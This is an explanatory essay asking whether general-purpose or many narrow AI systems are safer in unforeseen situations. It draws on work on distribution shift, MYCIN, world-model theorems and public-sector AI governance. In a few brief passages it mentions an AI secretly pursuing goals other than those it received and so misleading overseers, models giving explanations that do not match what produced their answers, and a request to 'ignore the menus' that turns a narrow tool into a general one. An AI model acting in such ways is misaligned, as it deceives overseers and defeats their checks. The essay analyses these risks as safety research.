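# Are general-purpose AI systems safer than many narrow ones in unforeseen situations?

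## What narrow, general and unforeseen mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one job, such as checking chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. A general, or general-purpose, system such as ChatGPT can do many different jobs, including drafting a letter, fixing computer code and explaining a tax form. Both kinds sometimes meet conditions that nobody planned for, and people who study AI safety disagree about which does less harm when that happens. Some expect a general system to cope better because it has learned from a wider range of cases. Others prefer many specialised systems that people can specify and check one by one. Still others think breadth matters less than whether a system can recognise an unfamiliar situation and stop.

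People disagree partly because they use these words differently. "General" has several meanings in this literature, and some writers use it loosely to mean "powerful" or "independent". An "unforeseen" event may be an unusual situation or an unusual use of the system.

### Three ways to measure generality

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess, and general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. Most systems fall between these extremes, so *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a scale. A level 1 system masters a single task and cannot transfer the skill even to a closely related one. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, such as board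 games, and level 3 covers domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. A level 5 system could do every cognitive task that people do.

Systems in the middle of the scale are hard to classify. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, as narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact. Neither classification is a mistake, since they use different measures.

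One measure of generality is how many uses a system's makers intend for it. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, who favour specialised systems, point out in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025) that nobody knows how to count uses. If a language model translates messages on a social network, its use might be "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (repeatedly guessing the next fragment of text, which is how the model produces its output). A definition can also be too broad. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) warned that wording then under discussion in the European Union might classify linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data, as general-purpose AI.

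El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards another measure, the number of tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. They suggest reading it off the list of functions that the system offers to other software, though they admit that the measure lacks rigour. On this measure, a recommender with trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is still narrow if users can only get recommendations from it. But counting functions can mislead, because a single function that continues whatever text it receives will translate, summarise or write code, depending on the text. The measure should therefore count the tasks that users can get done, even if the system offers few functions.

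The remaining measure is what the system learned from. Developers of general systems usually begin with a base model, a large model trained on broad data, which they or other companies then turn into products. Aguirre appeals to training when he rejects the idea that language models are narrow because they only predict words. He argues that predicting text of every kind takes many different skills. The European Commission also has an indicator based on training, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), but it uses the amount of computation and the type of output, not the variety of the data. A system's training can also differ from its purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that developers sometimes use self-supervision, the training method behind base models, to build systems for specific tasks.

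A system can be narrow by one of the three criteria and general by another. Suppose a company builds a translation tool on a large language model and gives it a text box and two language menus. The tool is narrow in purpose but general in training data, because the base model learned from recipes, court rulings, program code and much else. Whether it is narrow in the tasks users can request depends on the engineering. If it translates whatever anyone types, it offers one task. If a user can type "ignore the menus and write me a cover letter" and get a cover letter, the company has released a general system labelled as a narrow one.

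All three measures bear on safety, since breadth of training affects which conditions are familiar to the system and purpose affects what its makers thought to test. But the range of tasks users can request gives the best definition for a dispute about safety, because the alternatives tend to settle the dispute in advance. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as typically needing human reprogramming when its context changes a little, which makes general systems better at coping with change by definition. One definition Aguirre offers favours narrow systems instead, because it makes their scope and behaviour about as predictable as those of ordinary software. A definition based on tasks assumes neither. A narrow system is then an AI system built to do one task or a small, specified set of tasks, and a general system is one that outside users can ask to do a wide, open-ended range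 of them. The translation tool, if the company locks it down properly, is a narrow system made from a general base model.

### Why a good test score says little about new conditions

A system's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind occurred. Distribution shift is any difference between those cases and the ones the system meets in use.

For example, a fruit-packing plant might train a camera system to separate apples from pears. Staff photograph 10,000 pieces of fruit, train the system on 9,000 of the pictures and keep 1,000 back as a test. So far, every apple at the plant has been red and every pear green. Training could therefore produce a system that follows the rule "red means apple", or one that follows the rule "round means apple". Both would score 100% on the training pictures and the test. If a lorry then delivered green apples, the system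 using the colour rule would send them all to the pear bin, while the one using the shape rule would sort them correctly.

The test could not have warned the staff, because its pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures. In symbols, if $P$ is the training distribution, $f$ the learned rule and $\ell$ a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, then a held-back test estimates

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

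the average error on cases drawn from $P$. For both rules that is 0. The lorry brings a new distribution $P'$, consisting only of green apples, on which the colour rule has an average error of 1 and the shape rule an average error of 0. Knowing $R_P$ exactly would not help.

A shift can also be just a change in how common familiar cases are. If one fruit in a thousand had always been a green apple, the colour rule would have been right 99.9% of the time, which most managers would accept. But if green apples later made up half the fruit, the same rule would get half of it wrong.

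D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different rules that do equally well on held-back data. They trained the same kind of system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes a model's starting values), and then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in some relevant way. Ordinary test scores stayed about the same from one copy to the next, but stress-test results varied. They found this pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The variation suggests that the training data alone did not force the errors, because if it had, we would expect identically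 trained systems to share the same defects.

Sometimes the training data do force the error. D'Amour and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried real information in the training pictures, so the rule with the best test score had to use it, whereas in the fruit plant a good rule and a bad rule tie on the test. The ink rule is bad because a patient whom no doctor has yet examined has no ink.

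Both are examples of misgeneralisation, in which behaviour that was right in training carries over wrongly to new cases. The experiments date from 2020 and don't measure how often today's much larger models fail, but the same reasoning applies to any system trained on examples and tested on more of the same kind. A base model trained on pictures from all over the internet would have seen many green apples, which would break that tie. Other ties may remain in cases that are rare everywhere.

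Stress tests help, but only so far. Someone has to think of green apples before anyone can test for them.

### Unforeseen situations and unforeseen uses

A situation can be a distribution shift without being unforeseen, because "distribution shift" describes data and "unforeseen" describes what people expected. Engineers who train a driving system in California can foresee snow, but snow is still a shift. A request to a base model can also surprise the model's designers and yet closely resemble thousands of training examples, because the training data contain so much. A good part of the argument for general systems depends on this difference between what the designers anticipated and what the data covered.

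A situation is unforeseen when a system doing its intended job meets conditions that its designers did not anticipate and its tests did not cover. Suppose the translation tool's makers had everyday messages between friends in mind. During a flood, people start sending pleas for help in a mixture of two languages, spelled by ear and full of village names. The tool is still translating messages, but under conditions that nobody tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as consistent performance under the conditions for which a system was designed, so a tool could be reliable in that sense and still fail here.

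An unforeseen use is one that a system's designers did not plan for. For example, a border official might paste an asylum seeker's written statement into the same tool, compare the translation with an earlier interview, and treat small differences in wording as signs of lying. The tool may be working as well as it did in testing, and the harm comes from what the official does with an ordinary translation. A mechanism that detects strange inputs might well catch the flood messages, but it would not catch this use, because the statement may look like any other text.

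The more tasks a system can perform, the more ways people can use it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general-purpose agents may behave unexpectedly when people apply them in contexts nobody anticipated. Uses are even harder to foresee for the maker of a base model, who, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* points out, may not know how or for what purpose others will adapt it.

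### Generality is not autonomy or capability

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or control, and capability is how well it performs. Debates about safety often conflate the three, partly because the best-known general systems now score high on all of them. Many of these systems work as agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, although Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the term has no standard definition.

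Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and efficacy, meaning how much it can change its surroundings.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with software tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
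| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The chatbots in the table are several generations old, but the ratings still show that the properties vary separately. The Waymo car has the most autonomy and the most power to affect the physical world, but is less general than either chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also classes self-driving cars as narrow systems.

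Capability is also distinct from generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as treating performance as depth and generality as breadth, with autonomy as a third axis. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the scheme placed AlphaGo at its "virtuoso" level, which requires the skill of the top 1% of skilled adults, and the general chatbots of the time at the lowest AI level, roughly equal to an unskilled person. Even high capability does not determine how a system will behave. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks.

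People also largely choose how much autonomy a system has. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure the system, not to the tools it can access. One company can put a base model behind a text box and have a person approve every step, while another lets the same model work through a long job alone. Aguirre's proposal to avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system depends on developers being able to separate them. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, that is weak evidence against generality, because a narrow backup program with permission to delete files could have done the same.

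### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The question needs a fixed set of jobs. Suppose a hospital wants AI for twenty of them, including booking appointments, translating leaflets, checking prescriptions and reading scans. It could give all twenty to one general system, or to copies of it. Or it could buy twenty narrow systems. Patients, permissions and the staff on call should be the same either way, or else the comparison will measure differences in autonomy or supervision. The quantity to compare is expected harm: the number of failures expected, multiplied by the average harm of each. Adding up over the jobs gives

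$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{20} N_i h_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of failures expected in job $i$ and $h_i$ is their average harm. The narrow option also needs a term for failures in passing work from one system to another. If all twenty narrow systems run on the same base model, they may share its faults, and the two options are less different than they look.

Comparing one chess program with one chatbot doesn't answer the question. The chess program will look safer because it does so little. The worst it can normally do is lose a game, while the chatbot may give someone bad medical advice. But without the chatbot, people will still want medical advice, contracts and code. Other systems will have to supply them, and the comparison should count those systems' failures too. It would be just as unfair to fault the chess program for being unable to translate a leaflet, since nobody proposes using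 it for that.

Fixing the list of jobs leaves a difficulty, because staff who have a general system will sooner or later ask it to do a twenty-first job that nobody listed or tested. The narrow systems may offer no way to ask for it. If the hospital counts the harm from that extra job against the general system, it should presumably count the benefit too, and either could be large enough to reverse the result.

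## The case that general systems are safer

Any hospital job depends on facts outside that job. A patient who needs an antibiotic may also be dangerously short of fluid, and a program that covers only antibiotics can't take that into account. Supporters of general systems point to failures like this and argue that a system with broad knowledge will make fewer dangerous mistakes in conditions nobody planned for, because it can predict the consequences of its actions.

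### Specialist programs without common sense

The argument is much older than today's AI. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, used the example of MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge, in this case as if-then rules. It asked the doctor about symptoms and laboratory results, applied its rules to the answers and recommended antibiotics. On the cases its designers had in mind, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

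If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the treatment ended.

MYCIN's rules about tetracycline were correct. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy adds that the program did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. The doctors who supplied the rules had considered those effects, but MYCIN only applied the rules. It could not compare how long the drug would take to work with how long the patient had to live.

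McCarthy called such programs brittle. They are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually don't detect when a case falls outside it. MYCIN did sometimes stop. For example, if a doctor entered a bacterium identified after the program was finished, it displayed "unrecognized response". The cholera case was worse because MYCIN accepted the input and returned an ordinary-looking prescription.

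McCarthy expected the doctor to notice the problem and look elsewhere for a way to treat the diarrhoea. He wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well provided its user had common sense. The doctor supplied the general knowledge that MYCIN lacked. If a hospital takes the doctor out of the process, the machine has to contain that knowledge.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to spend a decade building a large database of facts about the world by hand, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, explained why they thought this would help. They argued that an expert system performs very well until a case falls outside its knowledge, and then its performance drops steeply. People have limits too, but they are competent over a wider range and their performance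 declines more gradually, because they also have more general knowledge to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can try general electronics, then a comparison with water pipes (look for a leak or a break), and finally switching it off and on. A program for diagnosing skin diseases has no such general knowledge, so if it were given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, it might diagnose measles.

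Lenat and Feigenbaum called this the Breadth Hypothesis, and admitted that they didn't have as much hard evidence for it as for their other main claim, that expert performance comes mostly from specific knowledge of the task. Lenat and colleagues also noted that people turn to general knowledge reluctantly because it is less powerful. A supporter of general systems can therefore accept that a specialist may be better at its own work, and still argue that in an unfamiliar case, a mediocre answer from general knowledge usually does less harm than a confident answer from rules that no longer apply.

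Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a similar argument about machine learning in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. According to McLaughlin's (2019) review, also titled *Rebooting AI*, they think a machine that grasps time, space and causality could follow general instructions, such as that a robot may not injure a human being. Following such an instruction takes wide knowledge. A kitchen robot, for example, would have to expect that a toddler may pull on a pan handle that sticks out over the edge of the stove, and no programmer can list every hazard like that. InfoQ's *Book Review Rebooting AI* reports that Marcus and Davis consider good engineering, human values and regulation necessary for safe AI, in addition to common sense.

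They wanted AI programs to hold this knowledge in symbolic form, and doubted that deep learning, the method behind today's base models, would supply it. Much of that doubt has proved wrong, since ordinary chatbots now contain facts such as cholera patients' need for fluids. But their argument that machines need wide knowledge to be safe doesn't depend on whether people type in that knowledge or training supplies it.

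All these writers wanted systems with broad knowledge, though, not necessarily systems that do a broad range of tasks. A version of MYCIN with common sense would still only give medical advice, so it would be a narrow system, like the locked-down translation tool made from a base model. Their argument favours general systems outright only if developers find it hard to give a system broad knowledge without also letting people use it for many tasks.

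### The toaster argument

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give a more basic reason why a system might need wide knowledge to be safe. They begin with ordinary engineering. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine what could go wrong inside it, such as a failing valve or an overheating core, and design it so that none of these failures ends in catastrophe. The designers of a toaster imagine bread and a heating element. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designers' minds, so if someone puts cloth in the toaster, it heats the cloth as it would bread, and the cloth may catch fire.

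A list of approved actions protects people only from events that its designers imagined, and even some narrow AI systems can't work from one. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't because there are far too many chess positions to list, and a program following its programmers' list would have played no better than they did. The programmers gave up the ability to predict individual moves, but they still had good reason to predict that the moves would tend to steer the game towards a win.

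The rules of chess define a win, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that there may be no simple description of good behaviour for a system that acts in thousands of different contexts, including some that no person has yet met. Its engineers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, as doing things whose consequences don't harm people. This specification works only if the system predicts the consequences of its actions, which a toaster, for example, can't do. A system therefore has to predict some of the consequences itself if it is to act safely in contexts its designers didn't plan for.

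Proponents cite humans as an example of how much foresight makes possible. Humans never encountered a vacuum during their evolution, but people have walked on the Moon because they could work out beforehand what the trip would require.

This argument doesn't show that a general-purpose robot is safer than a toaster. A toaster can do little harm beyond starting a kitchen fire, and a cheap fuse that cuts the power when the casing overheats would protect against fires from cloth, paper and plastic without representing any of them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't recommend general systems over narrow ones either. They describe the safety problems of single-domain AI as relatively easy to envisage, and those of general AI as a different class of problem. Their argument is strongest where stopping the system would also do harm. In the cholera case, for example, a program that declines to prescribe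 anything leaves the patient to die of dehydration.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky acknowledge that foresight also makes a system harder to check. Engineers can check how a reactor responds to each failure on their list. If they can't list the contexts an AI system will face, they can't check its behaviour in all of them, and must instead "verify what the system is trying to do". Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who has no idea whether a new aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very, very safe. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a system searches for solutions people would call ethical, but they still couldn't predict which solution it would find. Their approval would be meaningful only if the inspection never passed an unsafe system.

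### Why an agent that adapts must know causes

The toaster argument is informal, but Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, for a large class of decisions, no shortcut lets a system cope with new conditions without a picture of how the world works.

In their setting, the environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent observes some of them, makes one decision, and receives a score $U$ that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Conditions then shift through an intervention, which means that something outside the system changes a variable, for instance by fixing it at one value, or changes it only some of the time. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Real shifts are often unannounced, which makes them harder to handle, so an agent facing them also needs any knowledge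 it would need in this setting.

Regret is the difference between the best average score anyone could get and the average score the agent gets. Write $\sigma$ for a shift, $\pi_\sigma$ for the agent's way of deciding after it, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ for the best possible way. Richens and Everitt consider agents whose regret never exceeds some amount $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every shift } \sigma.$$

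If $\delta = 0$, the agent always decides perfectly. An observer who knows the scoring rule and sees the agent's decisions under every shift can then reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. If $\delta$ is small but nonzero, the reconstructed model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. Apart from the scoring rule, the observer has only the agent's decisions to work from, so the agent must have learned this information in some form.

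An invented example shows how the reconstruction works. A hospital's records show that patients who take a certain drug are often dehydrated. The drug might be causing the dehydration, or doctors might be prescribing it to people who are already dehydrated, and the records alone fit both explanations. Software on the ward makes one decision, whether to put every patient on a drip, and it can't examine patients individually. A drip scores +1 for a dehydrated patient and −1 for anyone else, and no drip scores 0.

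In fact the drug causes dehydration in 80% of the people who take it. Now imagine a ward where a share $q$ of the patients take the drug and nurses have just rehydrated all the others. Per patient, the drip scores on average

$$q\,(0.8 - 0.2) - (1-q) = 1.6q - 1,$$

which is above zero when $q$ is more than 0.625. Perfect software therefore starts ordering drips when 62.5% of the ward is on the drug. An observer who doesn't know the figure of 80% can call it $p$, write the average score as $2pq - 1$, and see that the switch comes where $p = 1/(2q)$. A switch at 0.625 gives $p = 0.8$.

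The observer can do the same for people the hospital has taken off the drug, this time mixing them with patients who are certainly dehydrated. Suppose the answer is 10%. Putting people on the drug or taking them off it changes how many are dehydrated, so the drug is a cause. If doctors had only been prescribing it to patients who were already dehydrated, the two figures would have been the same.

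The example also shows how regret affects the accuracy of the observer's estimate. Suppose the software switched at 70% instead of 62.5%. The observer would then infer a risk of about 71% instead of 80%, and on a ward just short of the 70% mark the software would lose 0.12 points per patient. Smaller losses would require a switching point closer to 62.5%, which would make the observer's estimate more accurate. Richens and Everitt also ran their procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 small random environments, and recovered the causal models from the agents' decisions.

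The proof holds only under certain conditions. It fails in some finely balanced environments, but a randomly chosen environment would almost never be one of them. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not change the variables that determine its score. A program that labels scans meets this last condition, but one that drives a car does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like driving. The agent must also cope with every intervention on every variable, which no existing system does. An agent that copes with fewer interventions may have learned only part of the model.

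The theorem strongly supports the view that a system must understand causes to cope with change. But a narrow system, such as the ward software with its single task, would need a causal model just as much as a general one to be robust enough. The theorem also doesn't imply that a general system has such a model. Richens and Everitt point out that some training data, like the hospital records, fit more than one causal explanation, and an agent trained only on such data can't learn which is true.

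### General agents and world models

A second theorem is about variety of goals, which is closer to what people mean by generality. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives instructions made up of several sub-goals. One of their examples is a maintenance robot told to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. They assume that the agent sees its whole environment and that the environment's rules never change. They also assume that, for every instruction with up to $n$ sub-goals in a row, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

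They prove that the agent's choices then contain a world model, meaning a set of predictions about what each action will lead to. To extract it, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and notes which option it goes for, since a competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed. If an action in some situation leads to a particular next situation with probability $P$, the observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ whose error is limited by

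$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an event has a probability of 50% and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ can manage 11 sub-goals in a row, the estimate of that probability is within about 24 percentage points of the truth. If the agent can manage 101, the estimate is within about 7 points. Agents therefore need accurate knowledge to complete long tasks. The same paper proves that agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model.

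Real agents would rarely meet the condition on every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that didn't meet it. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the rules of the environment with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer tasks.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, which limits its support for general systems. For an event with a probability of 1%, the agent with 101 sub-goals has a permitted error of about 1.5 percentage points, so an observer could extract a model in which the event never happens and the bound would still hold. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not have learned unlikely outcomes, and many of the situations that designers fail to foresee are unlikely.

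They also compare the two theorems and find that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could plan perfectly well if it knew how often drug-taking and dehydration would occur together after each of its actions, even if it didn't know which caused the other. It would need that causal knowledge once something else altered either one. A system can therefore handle a very wide range of tasks and still lack the knowledge it needs in unfamiliar conditions.

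### Good predictions can serve bad aims

Neither theorem shows that an agent with an accurate model will use it for good ends. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse result, that someone with the full causal model can work out the best decisions for any scoring rule that depends on the variables in it. The model of the ward would be equally useful to a doctor who wants patients to recover, a manager who wants to use as few drips as possible, and someone who wants to poison patients.

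The toaster argument requires a system that foresees consequences and avoids the harmful ones. The theorems are about foreseeing consequences. Whether the system avoids the harmful ones depends on its goal, which might be wrong because its designers described it badly or because training produced a different goal from the one they intended. A general system with a bad goal and a good world model would be more dangerous than MYCIN, which couldn't plan.

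Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help with safety, because overseers could extract a capable agent's world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The more capable the agent, the more accurate the model would be. That might ease part of the verification problem that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. However, the procedure infers the model from the agent's goals and behaviour, so overseers would still have to find out what the agent was trying to do. If it were secretly pursuing something other than the goals it received, they would misinterpret its choices.

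### Which systems might arrive first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, made a different case for generality, based on timing. In 2019 Dai responded to Eric Drexler's proposal to provide advanced AI as a collection of separate services. Some services would reduce the risks from AI and others would increase them, so the order in which they appear matters a good deal. Dai suspected that many of the risk-reducing services need high-level general reasoning, especially those that deal with what Dai called human safety problems, such as people's openness to manipulation. Many of the risk-increasing services could be narrow technical problem-solvers. If narrow abilities are easier to build, the dangerous services would tend to come first.

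In software security, for example, a program that finds flaws needs to understand code. Deciding whom to tell about a flaw, how long to keep it secret and whether the person asking is an attacker also requires knowledge of companies, law and human motives. A society that allowed only narrow tools might have programs that find flaws years before it had a competent adviser on how to handle the flaws.

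Dai thought general agents were highly unsafe by default, but said the right advances in safety research might make them safe. Dai thought a collection of services would also be quite unsafe and hard to make safe. Dai therefore opposed pushing for services until people understood the strategic situation better, and thought any forecast of their safety should have very wide error bars.

The prediction about order looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because general language models have arrived and can do some of both kinds of work. The claim about what each kind of work requires doesn't depend on the order, but it too is mainly about reasoning. A security adviser that could reason about almost anything would meet Dai's requirement, but it would still be narrow if users could consult it only about software flaws.

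### Judgement instead of rules

Companies that sell general systems have to decide how those systems should behave in cases nobody anticipated. Anthropic set out its approach for its Claude models in January 2026 in *Claude’s Constitution*, a document it uses in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement, which a model can apply to the case at hand, to giving it clear rules.

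By their account, firm rules let people know in advance what a model must do, make violations easy to spot, and make the model harder to manipulate. But the people who write rules can't anticipate every situation, and a model can do harm by following a rule where it no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot to give instructions for treating serious illness. The rule would prevent a good deal of bad advice, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling a family with a cholera patient and no doctor within reach how to mix clean water, sugar and salt into a drink that could keep the patient alive.

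Askell and colleagues give two reasons for trusting judgement. The first is that Claude is highly capable, and people let experienced professionals use their judgement rather than follow a rigid checklist. The second is that they believe training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even where that didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. That attitude could then affect how it behaves in situations that don't involve emotions. This is their current understanding, and experiments can test it.

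The first reason depends on how well the comparison with professionals holds. A hospital trusts a senior doctor's judgement partly because colleagues have watched that doctor handle hard cases for years, and because doctors share most of their instincts with the people who assess them. Developers can watch a model handle far more cases than any doctor will see, but they have less reason to assume that it will behave the same way in unfamiliar ones.

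Anthropic uses firm rules as well as judgement. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate, and they favour firm rules where errors would have severe consequences, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would encourage manipulation. They also want Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical views, because imperfect training might have given it harmful values without anyone noticing.

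Outside these limits, Claude's behavior is considerably less predictable. According to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the constitution has seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen competing values, such as privacy and the rule of law, that Claude has to weigh without any fixed order. The approach works only if the developer succeeds in training the model to follow the spirit of the document in situations nobody anticipated, which is difficult, according to another Lawfare article. A tester can check a ban on certain instructions by asking for them in many different ways. But to check how the model weighs fourteen values, the tester would need to know the right answer in each case, and nobody has yet worked out the answer for an unforeseen case.

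Predictability also matters to the people affected by a system's decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of judges following precedent, which lets people write contracts knowing how the courts will treat them. Similarly, a nurse who can't tell which instructions the system will carry out and which it will reconsider has to check on all of them, even the routine ones.

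## The case that many narrow systems are safer

The nurse would have less to check with a narrow program, because its makers could have written down in advance what it does with each kind of instruction. People who favour many narrow systems base much of their case on this. They argue that a fixed job lets people measure how well a system works and limit what it can access, and makes losing control of it less likely. Each system will still meet cases it can't handle, but its owners will have a better idea of where its limits are.

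### Measuring a fixed job

Public-sector guidance on AI usually asks for accuracy, freedom from bias, explainability and accountability. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that all four became achievable because early systems were narrow, and that general systems remove the conditions that made this possible. The paper is about policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

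Suppose a police force wants a program that flags emergency calls involving domestic violence. It tests the program on 10,000 old recordings that were not used to train it, including 1,000 that officers later established did involve domestic violence. If the program flags 900 of those 1,000, it misses 10%. Say 800 of the 1,000 callers spoke English and 200 spoke through an interpreter, and the program missed 48 of the English calls and 52 of the interpreted ones. The miss rates are then 6% and 26%, so the program works much worse for callers who need an interpreter. Staff can add more interpreted calls to the training data and measure again.

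Now suppose the force asks a general system to write a summary of each call for the officer on duty. Relins and Birks point out that there is no agreed standard for a correct answer of this kind. A summary could be true in every sentence and still leave out that the caller was whispering. Bias is also harder to find, because it may lie in word choice, such as calling one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". An error rate won't reveal that, so somebody has to read the summaries, and read new ones whenever the developer changes the model.

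The flagging program is also easier to explain. Staff can change one input at a time, such as by removing the caller's address, and see whether the flag changes. That can expose a false clue, like the surgical ink in the skin pictures, before anyone relies on it. An officer can ask a general system to explain its summary and will get a confident answer, but Relins and Birks cite several experiments in which the reasons models gave did not match what had produced their answers.

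Accountability depends on whether the officer or the program makes the assessment. A flag leaves the officer to decide what to do, using knowledge that the program lacks. A written assessment does part of the officer's job. To check it properly, the officer would have to listen to the call and redo the assessment, which is the work the force hoped to save. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can't have both the full saving and real oversight. That is a little too strong, because supervisors could check one summary in fifty and learn roughly how often the system goes wrong, though this wouldn't help callers whose summaries weren't checked.

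Building a narrow tool required developers to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors, and this was much of the safety work. A new application of a general system needs only a prompt, so a police force can skip these steps, and applications can multiply faster than anyone can examine them. Relins and Birks acknowledge that some narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice, but they advise choosing a narrow tool wherever the data and expertise exist to build one, and writing down the reason where they don't.

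Part of this argument depends on the job rather than on whether the system is narrow or general. Summaries would be hard to score even if they came from a narrow program that did nothing else, and answers of "flag" or "don't flag" would be easy to score even if they came from a general system limited to those two answers. The advice works best where an organisation can do without the open-ended job.

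The 10% figure also applies only to calls like the old ones and, as the fruit-packing example showed, is a poor guide to new conditions. But a fixed job gives people a record of where the tool has been tested. If the force starts accepting emergency reports by text message, everyone can see that the program has never processed one. If the force used a general system that already handles text messages, nobody would have an obvious reason to check whether it had been tested on emergency reports.

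### Safety depends on the surroundings

Reliability is a property of a component, while safety depends on how the component, the people, the rules and the equipment work together. A component can therefore fail often without hurting anyone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong, but crews get fresh measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. Even a component that works perfectly can do great harm, such as an accurate face-recognition system used by people who want to persecute a minority.

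Dobbe takes this distinction from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complicated systems, and especially from the engineer Nancy Leveson's work. The distinction suggests a reply to the story of MYCIN and the cholera patient, since a sensible doctor would have made up for what the program lacked. On this view, designers should ask what the whole arrangement does in an unfamiliar case, and a program with known gaps may be easier to fit into a safe arrangement than one with unknown gaps.

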